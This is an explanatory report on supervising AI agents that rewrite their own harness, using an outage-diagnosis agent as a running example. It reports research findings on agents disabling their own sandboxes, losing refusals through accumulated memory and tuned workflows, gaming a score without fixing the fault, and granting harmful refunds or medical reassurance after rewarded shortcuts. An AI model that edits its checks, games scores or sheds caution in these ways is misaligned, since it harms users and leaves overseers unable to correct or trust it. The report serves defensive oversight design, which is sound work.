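# Outside supervision of AI agents that modify themselves

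## What does a self-modifying agent change, and what is outside its reach?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or searching a file, and reading the result before it chooses the next. The model by itself only turns text into more text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, assembles what the model reads at each step, runs the commands it writes, keeps notes between sessions and ends the process when the task is over. People usually write the harness, but in a number of systems from 2025 and 2026 the agent can rewrite parts of it, sometimes in the middle of a task.

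A self-modifying agent is harder to supervise than a fixed program because its behaviour at the end of a week may depend on instructions and code that no person wrote and that did not exist at the start. Here, "supervisor" means the whole system outside the agent that watches, limits, stops and restores it, and that the agent cannot edit. Building a supervisor requires knowing what the agent can edit, which can be more than its designers intended.

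### The agent and its harness

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability have come from the harness, the software around the model, while the model stayed the same. In their example, a programming agent without a harness must keep the layout of a large code repository, the project's conventions and the state of its own work in a single prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. With a good harness, stored memory supplies the layout, written procedures supply the conventions, and software checks the outputs.

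*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven functions of a harness: running the loop, offering tools, assembling the model's input, keeping memory, shortening the input when it gets too long, delegating work to other agents, and providing the infrastructure in which everything runs. The infrastructure includes permissions, logs and sandboxes, which are isolated environments where code can run without affecting anything else. Since this definition makes these controls part of the harness, saying that an agent "can edit its harness" does not make clear whether it can edit the controls.

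The example from here on is an agent that looks for the cause when one of an online shop's several dozen small services fails. It reads logs and measurements, keeps notes on past incidents, and writes small diagnostic programs. It also starts subagents, other agents that each do part of its task, to read the logs of different services in parallel. It reports the likely cause to an engineer but does not repair anything itself.

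Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment similar to this example in *Exo*. They let an agent edit its own harness while it worked through 21 faults that a benchmark had injected into running services. The agent built a tool that collects unhealthy service instances, odd configuration changes and suspicious log lines in one call. It revised the tool five times and wrote five more tools for narrower questions. The evaluation used 20 further incidents with the same families of fault in different applications. The agent's median diagnosis took 53 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for the same starting harness without the ability to edit itself, and correctness was comparable.

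Self-modification means a change an agent makes to its own harness that affects its later behaviour. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, treat training the model and adapting its tools, memory and skills as separate routes to a better agent. Wei and colleagues give practical reasons for the second route: it avoids retraining, it works with commercial models whose weights the user never sees, and it leaves text and code that people can read and compare between versions. That readability also helps a supervisor. Adding entries to a log or shortening the context by a fixed rule does not count as self-modification, but rewriting the rule does.

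### What the agent can change

Changing its memory is the mildest way an agent can modify itself. Jiang and colleagues distinguish short-term memory, which holds the context of the current task, from long-term memory, which persists across sessions. Suppose the outage agent saves a note that the payment service logs a harmless timeout warning every night at two. When a fault next occurs at night, the harness retrieves the note and the agent skips the warning, although none of its programs have changed. Rewriting the function that retrieves notes is a larger change because it affects every note at once, so Wei and colleagues class it as a change to the machinery.

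Prompts and skills have more influence, because the model reads them as instructions. A skill is a written procedure, sometimes with code, that the harness loads for suitable tasks. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent writes behavioural rules for itself after a failure, and software outside the agent controls which rules persist. The outage agent might write a rule to check recent deployments before reading any logs. That rule would affect how it handles every incident, whereas a memory entry has an effect only when it is retrieved.

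When an agent makes its own tools, it begins to write programs. Wei and colleagues' main distinction is between state that the model interprets, such as notes, instructions and the order of ready-made steps, and revisions to executable code. The difference matters because the model reads a mistaken note each time the note is used and may notice that it does not fit, whereas a mistaken program runs without that check. Krentsel and colleagues also distinguish a script left in the agent's working folder, which the model has to remember, from a tool built into the harness, which can appear in the model's input from then on.

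The agent can also change its subagents and how they are connected, including how many it starts, what each one reads, which tools each one has, and where the results go. The outage agent may begin with one log reader per service and later settle on one per suspected fault. Any flaw in the template it uses for these readers affects all of them. An agent that starts other agents can also keep starting more. Zhou and colleagues report that, for this reason, harnesses in commercial use cap the number of steps, the depth of delegation and the cost.

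Between calls to the model, the control loop determines what the model will see next, when the harness retries, and when it stops. In one Exo experiment, the agent played an online role-playing game for hours. Partway through, it changed how its own input was assembled so that the model saw only four summaries of earlier turns, while older strategy stayed in stored memory. Wei and colleagues point out that such edits can alter the inputs of components the agent did not change. If the outage agent's loop began passing on only the last two hundred lines of each log, the diagnostic tools would all still work, but the agent would base its diagnoses on less information.

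A self-modifying agent can even change the procedure that proposes its changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025 that produces and tests modified versions of itself, could edit its own code, but a fixed, hand-written step analysed its past results and chose what it would work on next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable too. Their program contains a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. The meta agent came to add persistent memory and a record of past performance. When the researchers moved an evolved program from reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots to grading mathematics, nearly all of the benefit that carried over came from the meta agent. In the main experiments, however, the program could not change how each new version was evaluated or the rule for choosing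 which versions to build on. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

This rough order reflects how much of the agent's later behaviour depends on the changed part. It is a poor guide to the damage a single edit can do. For example, a false note about which database is the backup could harm the shop more than a clumsy new tool.

### Reconfiguration in the middle of a task

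An agent can change several of these parts in one step. *ToolSelf* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a tool whose only purpose is to replace the agent's current configuration. A configuration has five elements: the current sub-goal, the strategy, the selected tools, the knowledge carried forward, and how the harness trims the agent's context.

When the agent judges that its configuration no longer suits the task, it writes a summary of the stage just finished and a request stating what should change and why. The reconfiguration tool stores the summary and returns instructions for writing a new configuration, along with the full list of available tools. The same model then writes the new configuration and continues under it with an empty working history, so it can no longer see anything it did not write down as knowledge or summary.

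Without extra training, the method raised the average accuracy of the model Qwen3-14B on five sets of research, assistance and programming tasks to 37.8%, from 25.9% for a plain agent. The paper's headline gain of 28.8 percentage points is for the smaller Qwen3-8B, after the researchers had also trained its weights. About 19 of those points were there before the training. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistance tasks, the smaller model used roughly three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) with the method as the plain agent did.

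ToolSelf lets an agent reset its goal and its tools at will, but the agent must pick the tools from a fixed pool and cannot build any. It also cannot rewrite the reconfiguration tool.

### The managed system and the managing system

Self-adjusting software is older than language models, and its engineers have a standard way of describing it. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) takes two principles from the computer scientist Danny Weyns. The first describes a self-adaptive system from the outside, as one that meets its goals despite change and uncertainty with little or no human help. The second is that it has two distinct parts inside: a managed system that does the work users want, and a managing system that monitors the managed system and changes it when needed. People can still do some of the managing themselves, or watch and step in when something goes wrong.

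The managing system usually follows a loop called MAPE-K, named for its four functions (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) and for knowledge. The loop comes from autonomic computing, IBM's programme for computer systems that manage themselves. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits the four functions to a 2003 article by Kephart and Chess, while *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) cites a 2005 IBM document.

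Suppose the online shop's pages must load within half a second, and a managing program looks after its services. The monitor collects load times, error counts and the number of running copies of each service. Analysis compares these figures with the goal, detects that search is too slow, and weighs the options, perhaps two more copies of the search service or fewer results per page. If adding copies is the better option, planning sets out the steps: start the copies, wait until they respond, and send them traffic. Execution carries out the steps. All four functions draw on shared knowledge, which holds the goals, past measurements and a model of how the services fit together. The monitor then takes new measurements, and the loop repeats. *Autonomic Microservice Management via Agentic AI and MAPE-K Integration* (2025) uses an AI agent to manage services of this kind, which the agent reads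 through sensors and changes through actuators.

The design of these systems determines what the manager can alter. According to *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022), the managed system must provide the interfaces through which the managing system adapts it. If the search service has a setting for the number of copies but none for its ranking formula, the manager can change the number of copies but not the formula. The manager is also a separate piece of software. *Model-Driven Engineering of Self-Adaptive Software with EUREMA* (Vogel and Giese, 2014) describes an "adaptation engine", adaptable software, and a feedback loop between them.

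### A manager inside the system it manages

The outage agent sits at two levels of this scheme. It does half of a manager's job for the shop's services, monitoring and analysing them. Its own harness also needs a manager. If the agent doesn't modify its harness itself, that manager is a developer or a separate optimising program that proposes a new harness, runs it on a set of test tasks and uses the scores to propose the next.

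A self-modifying agent takes over that job while it works. Krentsel and colleagues describe this as collapsing the optimiser into the controller, and say two properties of harnesses make it possible. The harness consists of files the agent can read, and the agent can change them with actions it already uses for its tasks, such as editing text and running tests. The outage agent, for example, can rewrite its log-reading tool between reading one log and the next. All the functions of MAPE-K may still take place, but the agent performs them on itself, without a separate manager.

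Self-adaptive software is a partial precedent. *Design Patterns for Self Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) contrasts the external approach, which uses a separate manager, with an internal approach that builds the adapting logic into the application, for instance as error-handling code. Most systems took the external approach because interwoven logic is hard to maintain and reuse. Programmers wrote that interwoven logic and it stayed as they wrote it, but a self-modifying agent can rewrite the logic by which it adapts. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) already describes MAPE-K loops as increasingly embedded in autonomous agents.

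Part of the argument for merging the two systems is necessity. An outside optimiser needs test tasks, but Krentsel and colleagues cite a study in which 75% of the teams interviewed evaluated their agents without a benchmark set. Long tasks also make each trial expensive, and a harness tuned in advance does not adapt when the work turns out differently. Their results favour merging when work repeats. When it does not, self-modification may never recover its cost. On game quests that each required different steps, their agent spent $0.28 per point, while two agents that did not rewrite their harnesses spent $0.24 and $0.21. A weaker model made few edits and did not reuse the tools it had built. The shop's agent is among the favourable cases because similar outages recur.

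Zhou and colleagues make a more direct comparison in ToolSelf. They had a separate copy of the same model write each new configuration, and average accuracy fell by 4.3 points with the larger model and 6.1 points with the smaller one. However, the separate copy saw only the request and the stage summaries, not the agent's full context. The test therefore shows that a manager with a limited view of the work does worse, but not how an outside manager with the complete record would have done.

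The old managing system improved the managed system and, because it was separate, also gave engineers a place from which to observe and control that system even when it misbehaved. An agent can take over the work of improvement while the means of control stay outside it. Exo, for instance, keeps a small protected layer of records and replacement rules beyond the agent's reach. The old architecture included this separation by default, but in a self-modifying agent someone has to build it in deliberately.

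### Adaptation scope

An agent's adaptation scope is everything it can change about itself, whether or not anyone meant it to. In a classical system, the list of interfaces defines this scope, but an agent with a command line has no such list. Its scope depends on which files its account can write to, which programs later load those files, and what its tools and subagents can write to. If a program reads its settings from a folder where the agent can save files, those settings are in scope, regardless of the documentation.

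*L3M* (2026) similarly complains that models write code to build their own tools, "but nothing states what authority that code holds". It adds that some self-improving agents have disabled their own sandboxes. Those sandboxes were always among the things the agents could change, even if the designers meant them to be the outer limit.

What an agent can change therefore varies from system to system. ToolSelf limits changes to five elements and a fixed pool of tools. In *Hyperagents*, the meta agent may edit any part of its codebase, but the scoring of the results stays fixed. Wei and colleagues include a similar limit in their definition, which lets a candidate harness revise its own internal checks but never the final assessment by which others judge it.

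The outage agent has a wide scope. Its workspace holds the harness's source code, and its account can write to the whole workspace.

| Part of the outage agent's setup | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on past incidents | Inside | The agent writes and deletes them |
| Standing instructions and skills | Inside | They are text files in the workspace |
| Diagnostic tools | Inside | The agent writes the code and the harness loads it |
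| Subagents and their wiring | Inside | The agent sets their number, instructions and tools |
| Control loop | Inside | Its source code sits in the workspace |
| Procedure for proposing changes | Inside | It is a prompt and a script in the same workspace |
| Alert rules that start the agent | Inside, by accident | They share a repository with the diagnostic tools |
| Model weights | Outside | Another company hosts the model, and the agent only sends it text |
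| Record of past actions | Outside | A separate program adds to it, and the agent can only read it |
| Credentials, permissions and sandbox settings | Outside | The agent's account cannot write to them |
| Final scoring of diagnoses | Outside | Engineers enter the true cause in a system that the agent can only read |
| Program that starts, stops and replaces the agent | Outside | It runs under a different account |

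The agent cannot change the services themselves because its account has read-only access to them. It can change the alert rules, although nobody planned this. An engineer put them in the same repository as the tools for convenience, so an agent tidying the repository could raise the threshold at which anyone, including the agent, is alerted to a fault. Removing the agent's write access to the folder containing the alert rules would prevent this. An instruction in its prompt to leave the alerts alone would not be enough, because the agent can edit the prompt.

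## How can a self-modifying agent fail?

Someone watching the outage agent from outside can tell whether it is still acting, whether its notes are still there, whether its diagnoses are right, whether it still refuses requests it should refuse, and what it costs. They usually cannot tell which line of code went wrong. The table sorts failures by these symptoms because a supervisor has to act on a symptom before anyone knows the cause. One bad edit can produce several symptoms at once.

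| Failure | What an outsider sees | Example in the outage agent | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or hang | The process ends, or runs on without acting | A faulty edit to the program that loads its tools | Argument from design, and test systems that discard broken versions |
| Lost history or memory | Notes or records shrink, and old mistakes return | A clean-up script overwrites useful notes | Argument from design |
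| Work that gets worse | Diagnoses arrive on time, but more are wrong | Two tools use different time zones | Scores on programming benchmarks |
| Less safe behaviour | Task scores hold or rise while refusals and precautions decline | The agent blames whatever cause earns quick approval | Experiments on several agents and models |
| Runaway loops or spending | Activity and cost climb without new results | Each retry starts more subagents | Experiments on cost, but not on runaways |

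### A fault that disables its own repair

The tool loader is a short program in the outage agent's harness. Before each call to the model, it reads every file in the tools folder and gives the model a list of available tools, including the log reader, the command line and the file editor. Suppose one slow diagnostic program keeps delaying the work, and the agent decides that every tool should declare a time limit. It adds a limit to its newest diagnostic, changes the loader to look for one, and successfully tests the loader on that file.

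At the next step the loader reads the whole folder. The file editor is an older tool with no declared limit, so the loader stops with an error and returns an empty list. The model receives the error message and may well work out the fix, one line that supplies a default value. But it cannot apply the fix, because writing to a file requires the editor or the command line, and the model gets both through the loader. Subagents cannot help, since they start with the same loader. Restarting the agent loads the same faulty file from disk.

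Krentsel and colleagues call this fate-sharing, where one faulty edit disables both the agent and the logic it would use to diagnose and repair itself. A separate manager would still be running and could restore the old loader. An engineer could also fix the fault in a minute with an ordinary text editor.

An edit carries this risk if it can break something the agent needs for the repair. A mistake in a single diagnostic program leaves the editor working, so the agent can fix the mistake. The agent could also have repaired the loader fault if the harness had supplied the command line in some other way.

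The same fault can look different from outside, depending on the harness. If the harness treats a reply with no action as the end of the task, the agent exits within seconds. If the harness prompts the model to try again, the process stays alive while the model repeatedly describes the same correction, and each call costs money. A check that only tests whether the process is running would miss this second kind of failure.

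Krentsel and colleagues present fate-sharing as a design problem. Their evaluation measures cost, time and correctness, not how often an edit breaks the agent.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that tests modified versions of itself, has a rule for this kind of breakage. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the design could not feasibly be implemented until capable language-model agents arrived. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test of each change. They argue that a proof is impossible in practice because even an obviously useful addition, such as a tool for running tests, may confuse a particular model.

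The system starts with one coding agent that has a command line and a file editor. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature, and adds it to its own code to make a new version. Each new version attempts a small set of programming tasks, and the better versions go on to larger sets.

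After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. A 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes, so these results are now dated. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists later systems, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a version partly by its descendants, and Live-SWE-agent, which builds tools while working on a problem.

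The system archives only versions that compile and can still edit code, and discards the rest. A version that can no longer edit code can neither solve the tasks nor modify itself again. Zhang and colleagues expected some self-modifications to be fatal, but a fatal one wastes only a single attempt because the parent remains in the archive.

An agent that edits itself in place has no such spare. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Gödel Agent, which changes itself by monkey patching, a technique for replacing parts of a program while it runs. After a faulty edit, Gödel Agent has to carry on with the same program that received the edit, as does the outage agent.

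### Lost history and memory

An edit can leave the agent running and still destroy what it has learned. Krentsel and colleagues say that self-edits can erase the agent's history of past actions, its memory, and the files it has produced for the task if nothing protects them. The history includes the record of earlier failed changes. Without that record, the agent may try a bad change again because it has no evidence that the change failed before.

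Suppose the outage agent writes a script to tidy its notes, and the script stores each note under the name of the service it concerns. A newer note then overwrites any older one about the same service. The agent loses its note that the payment service's 2 a.m. timeout is harmless and starts investigating the timeout again. The agent's own tests would probably pass, because the remaining notes are well formed and load correctly.

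Leaving material out of the model's input is a much smaller loss than deleting it. The game-playing agent in Exo, for instance, could still look up the older strategy that it had dropped from its input. The outage agent can delete its notes, but it cannot change the record of its past actions, so an engineer could at least find out when the notes were deleted. Here too, Krentsel and colleagues argue for the risk from the system's design and do not measure how often it happens.

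### Work that continues but gets worse

A modified agent may answer every alert on time but be wrong more often. A revised tool, like an edited control loop, can disrupt parts of the harness that the agent did not change. Wei and colleagues attribute this disruption to changed outputs and shared data. For example, the outage agent might change its log reader to report times in UTC while the tool that lists deployments still uses local time. Each tool works on its own, but the agent compares their times as if they were in the same time zone and blames a deployment that happened an hour after the fault began.

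Nobody outside sees an error message in this case. The only evidence is a rising share of wrong diagnoses, which appears after engineers have entered the true causes. A change may also improve the diagnosis of one kind of incident and worsen that of another, so an average over all incidents can hide the loss. Several changes that are harmless separately may also cause a failure when combined.

Zhang and colleagues found that twice in the line of versions leading to their best agent, a new version scored lower than its parent. The system recovered because its archive let it build on other versions as well as the weaker ones. In a comparison run that kept only the latest version still able to edit code, a poor modification made later improvements harder. An agent that overwrites its own harness while working is closer to that comparison run than to the full system.

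### Less safe behaviour while task scores rise

An agent can also improve by every measure its designers chose while becoming more willing to do harm. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution, which they define as self-improvement that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful results. They use θ for the agent, which consists of a model, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of steps and subagents). After each task, an update rule f produces a new agent, θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), where τ is the record of what the agent did and r is the feedback. Designers choose f to maximise total usefulness over many tasks. They usually define usefulness as performance, so a loss of caution counts against a change only if it also lowers performance.

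The researchers tested each of the four parts. Changes to the model's weights fall outside this report's definition of self-modification, but they also reduced safety. Versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 became less safe after training on tasks they had generated. When the researchers tracked two of the smaller models over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. An agent trained to operate a computer lost its tendency to refuse harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

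In an experiment on memory, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through 50 software problems in three rounds and distilled strategies from the results. It refused 99.4% of 160 requests to write malware before the exercise, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its input. Its weights had not changed, and it had practised only on ordinary programming.

Another memory test used no harmful requests. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. Each case ended with a request for which that shortcut would hurt the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, but none did so without the memory.

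The decline can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent behaved steadily until about the sixtieth, then began to give unsafe answers. The logs showed that it had just received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. The simulation covered only one scenario and ten test questions, so it shows that a sudden decline can happen but not how common it is. The outage agent could make a similar mistake if naming the latest deployment as the cause tended to close incidents quickly and please the engineers.

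The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to build a tool, and the second involved using a similar tool where security mattered. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. These figures don't show whether unsafe behaviour changed over time. Some failures came from a flaw in the tool itself, and others from the lack of a necessary check around a sound tool. In a separate example, an agent built a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records, where age and postal code can also identify a patient.

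An optimiser spent 20 rounds improving the workflow a Qwen2.5-72B agent used to solve programming problems. The best-scoring workflow made three independent attempts and chose among them. The agent's refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the workflow looked innocuous. The choosing step tended to pick the most detailed program, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one. The Darwin Gödel Machine also adopted the method of making several attempts and having a model choose the best. Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful behaviour in the resulting agents, but the benchmarks in their main experiments measured programming, not refusals.

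When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

### Why harmless experience makes agents less cautious

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied memory alone, and in more detail, in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and were then asked to take harmful actions. The weights of all seven models stayed fixed. The share of harmful requests the agents carried out rose in all 21 comparisons across three sets of tests, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

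The table shows some of these results and, in the two rows on malware, those of Shao and colleagues. The percentages are attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that succeeded. The tests differ too much to compare rows, but each row shows a change within one agent.

| Earlier experience or change | Model | Requests in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies from software problems | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Malware | 0.6% | 20.6% |
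| Workflow tuned for programming | Qwen2.5-72B | Malware | 54.4% | 83.1% |
| Harmless web tasks | GPT-4o | Harmful web tasks | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Harmless web tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harmful web tasks | 17.0% | 23.0% |
| Harmless household tasks | GPT-4o | Harmful household tasks | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Harmless household tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harmful household tasks | 30.1% | 39.0% |

A longer input can itself disturb a model's behavior, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control in which they removed the stored experience and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. In a run where experience had raised GPT-4o's rate on harmful web tasks from 37% to 51%, the longer instructions raised it only to 38%. Most of the increase therefore came from the content of the experience. Retrieving more entries at a time made the problem worse, even though each entry was harmless.

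Their explanation is that experience from successful tasks consists of procedures for getting things done, such as opening, placing, lighting or submitting, and contains almost nothing about when to stop. Most of the cases they examined that had turned from safe to unsafe involved such procedures. But in the household tests, between 18% and 39% of these cases turned unsafe because the experience had taught the agent the correct output format. Those agents had previously seemed safe because they couldn't complete the task. Part of the measured loss of safety is therefore a gain in competence, and any method that makes a weak agent more capable could have the same effect.

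The two teams agree that memory from ordinary work can weaken an agent's refusals, even in strong models, without any tampering or change to the weights. They differ on how the effect develops. The customer-service agent changed abruptly after one rewarded mistake, whereas Zhao and colleagues saw harmful compliance jump early and then stay high. In longer runs of about 800 steps, harmful compliance kept rising, and no model returned to its starting level.

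Zhao and colleagues let agents accumulate experience from 50 harmful tasks alongside the harmless ones. Stored examples of refusal limited the rise in harmful behaviour, but they also made the agents too ready to refuse, so the agents completed fewer ordinary tasks.

### Runaway loops and spending

An agent that controls its own loop can change its stopping conditions. Suppose the outage agent decides to repeat any diagnosis it is less than 90% confident in, starting a new set of subagents each time. This works until a fault destroys the logs it needs to reach that confidence. The agent then keeps starting subagents to read logs. Every process is responding and every subagent is busy, so the only signs of a problem are the bill and the missing diagnosis.

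A small version of this happened in Exo's game experiment. The agent's first combat tool repeatedly failed to attack a target, and the agent rewrote the tool to skip targets where it had stalled. The agent recovered because the loop was in a tool and the model could still see the failures. If the fault had been in the loop that calls the model, the agent might have had no chance to intervene. Zhang and colleagues put a strict time limit on each run of their agents for this reason. Shao and colleagues list unnecessary use of resources among the outcomes they did not study.

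A supervisor can't identify a runaway by high spending alone, because self-modification often costs more at first. Ten minutes into the game's combat task, Exo's agent had spent about $0.31, compared with $0.12 and $0.16 for two agents that did not rewrite their harnesses. It finished the task for $3.71, while the other two spent $7.26 and $7.95. Stopping it for overspending in the first ten minutes would have prevented that saving.

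Counting actions can mislead in the other direction. Wei and colleagues relay a report in which an agent built its own spreadsheet tools. On the first task, its tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but it took 54.9% more time and used 15.7% more tokens. A separate tally in the same report shows net savings from the second task onwards.

### Accident, attack and evasion

The failures above can all happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately. Shao and colleagues also tested this by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asking agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of the time, and 69.0% when the prompt told it to assess safety first. These figures measure how well agents notice planted code, not how often they write bad code themselves. Because an attacker can search for the cases where an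 agent fails, the rate of accidental failures can't be used to estimate the risk from attacks.

Many of the safety results come from deliberate tests of a problem that arose by accident. The coding agent lost its caution through ordinary work, but this did harm only when someone asked for malware. In the refund and medical cases, nobody had to ask for anything harmful, so they are closer to what might go wrong with the outage agent, whose users are engineers trying to repair a shop.

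In a side experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes raised its score without fixing the fault that the score was meant to measure. This would be deliberate evasion if the agent acted in order to get past the check. A supervisor needs to guard against such results whether or not anything like intention is involved, because the fault remains either way.

### From laboratory rates to deployed agents

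The direction of these results is more likely than their size to hold in other settings. Two teams using different agents, tasks and models found that ordinary experience makes agents less cautious, and the control for input length rules out longer inputs as the explanation. But the percentages depend heavily on how the researchers built the tests.

Most of the safety figures apply only when someone makes a harmful request. If one request in a thousand asks for malware, a rise in the success rate from 0.6% to 20.6% means about two additional harmful results in every ten thousand requests. The number would be far higher for a public chatbot under constant attack and far lower for an internal agent with a few trusted users. The 40 hand-written histories have a similar limit, because the researchers wrote each one so that the rewarded shortcut conflicted with the user's interest, while a real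 memory would also contain many cases where the two coincide. Shao and colleagues found similar results when they simulated the conversations, but they call for larger tests in realistic settings.

Deployment could also be worse than the laboratory because a deployed agent may collect experience for months, while Zhao and colleagues followed their agents for about 800 steps. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may start out more cautious. But a cautious start did not prevent the decline in the web tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's initial rate of 17% was the lowest of the seven models, and it still rose to 23%.

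These experiments provide no comparable laboratory rate for crashes, lost memory or runaway spending. Krentsel and colleagues report that Exo has handled roughly ten thousand tasks in production, but their evaluation covers the game and the benchmarks, not failures during that work. To estimate how often the outage agent will break its own tool loader, an operator would have to start by counting those failures.

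## Why should the supervisor be outside, and how is the boundary built?

The outage agent could check its own edits, but one bad edit could break both the agent and the check. For example, before using a changed tool, the agent could run a script that gets every tool from the tool loader, tries each one and reports any that fail. The script would catch many mistakes, and the agent knows better than anyone else what each edit was for. But the script depends on the code it tests. The faulty loader described earlier returns an empty list, so the script would try no tools and report no failures, even though its own code hadn't changed.

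### When one fault also disables the check

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the agent's edits are faulty and that an independent check misses 10% of those. Then 1% × 10% = 0.1% of all edits are faulty and still get through. Now suppose that the agent makes faulty edits at the same rate, but half of them also disable the check. That half all get through, which is 0.5% of all edits. The check still misses 10% of the other half, which adds 0.05%. The total is 0.55%, more than five times as high.

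In general, let f be the share of edits that are faulty, m the share of faulty edits that a working check misses, and s the share of faulty edits that disable the check. The share of all edits that are faulty and get through is:

f × (s + (1 − s) × m)

With s at one half, even a perfect check (m = 0) would let through 0.5% of edits. An engineer would therefore gain more by moving a mediocre check out of the agent's reach than by perfecting it where it is. The 0.55% figure also assumes that someone repairs the check each time an edit disables it. This happens once in every 200 edits on average, and if nobody notices, every later faulty edit also gets through.

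*The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026), a philosophical paper about AI companies that oversee their own systems, makes a similar argument without numbers. Sawaf argues that even a system that judged its own outputs flawlessly could not verify that its judgement was sound, because whatever made the system drift would make its judgement drift too. Self-evaluation can be reliable if the evaluator is plainly independent of what it measures, like a thermostat in a room, or if the two fail independently. Sawaf holds that an AI system judging itself meets neither condition.

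That conclusion is too absolute for a harness, where the overlap is a matter of degree. The value of s is high when a check calls the agent's own loader and low when the check carries its own copy of everything it needs. It can be low even if the check is in the same workspace, until an edit overwrites the copy. Running the check as a separate program does not guarantee independence. If that program imports the agent's loader, it fails when the loader fails. If it uses the same model to judge the edit, it may miss the mistake the model made when writing it, which raises m.

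### An outside adviser in engineering design

A separate supervisor might also help when nothing breaks, because an agent that has worked on a problem for a while can get stuck in one approach. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2026), in *Supervising Ralph Wiggum*, tested this on the design of a battery pack. The pack had to supply 48 amperes at 400 volts without exceeding 60°C, hold at least 50 ampere-hours (Ah), and fit within 1,000 by 1,000 by 250 millimetres. To get as much capacity as possible within those limits, the agent chose the number, position and spacing of standard lithium-ion cells and how to connect them. It could try up to 30 designs in a run.

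The researchers compared three arrangements over 30 runs each, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the plain loop, a numerical program checked each design against the requirements, and the agent kept revising until it had a valid design that it thought it could not improve. The self-regulating version added a summary of progress so far and instructions for the agent to set goals, judge whether it was improving or stalling, and identify the constraint that held it back. In the Co-Regulation Design Agentic Loop, a separate agent read the summary and the earlier designs, made those judgements, and suggested a strategy for the next attempt.

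| Arrangement | Mean capacity | Median capacity | Mean number of designs tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 72.07 Ah | 62.5 Ah | 9.07 |
| Self-regulation | 106.08 Ah | 100 Ah | 9.10 |
| Separate adviser | 141.17 Ah | 160 Ah | 9.37 |

All three differences in capacity were statistically significant, although self-regulation produced the best single design, at 192.5 Ah. The differences come from how the agents dealt with heat. Adding cells in parallel is a better remedy for an overheating pack than the more obvious one of widening the gaps between cells, which uses up space. Each parallel cell carries less current, and heat in a cell grows with the square of the current, so doubling the number of parallel cells cuts the heat in each to a quarter. The extra cells also add capacity. Final designs had more than about 6,000 cells in 20 of 30 cases with the adviser, 9 of 30 under self-regulation,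 and none with the plain loop.

The experiment used one task and one model, and it compared effort by counting designs, not calls to the model. That count leaves out the adviser's calls, so some of the gain may come from additional computation. Xu and colleagues suggest that the advice may have worked as a fresh reminder at each step. More importantly for a supervisor, the adviser could only make suggestions. The numerical program made the final validity check in all three arrangements, and the design agent could not modify itself or the adviser. The experiment therefore suggests that a separate agent can judge progress better than the one doing the work, even when both use the same model. It does not show how often an agent's faults would disable its own checks.

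### The reference monitor

Since the 1970s, computer security has had a standard for boundaries that a program must not cross. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's plan for doing this safely. The main danger was that a legitimate user's program would alter the operating system and switch off its controls.

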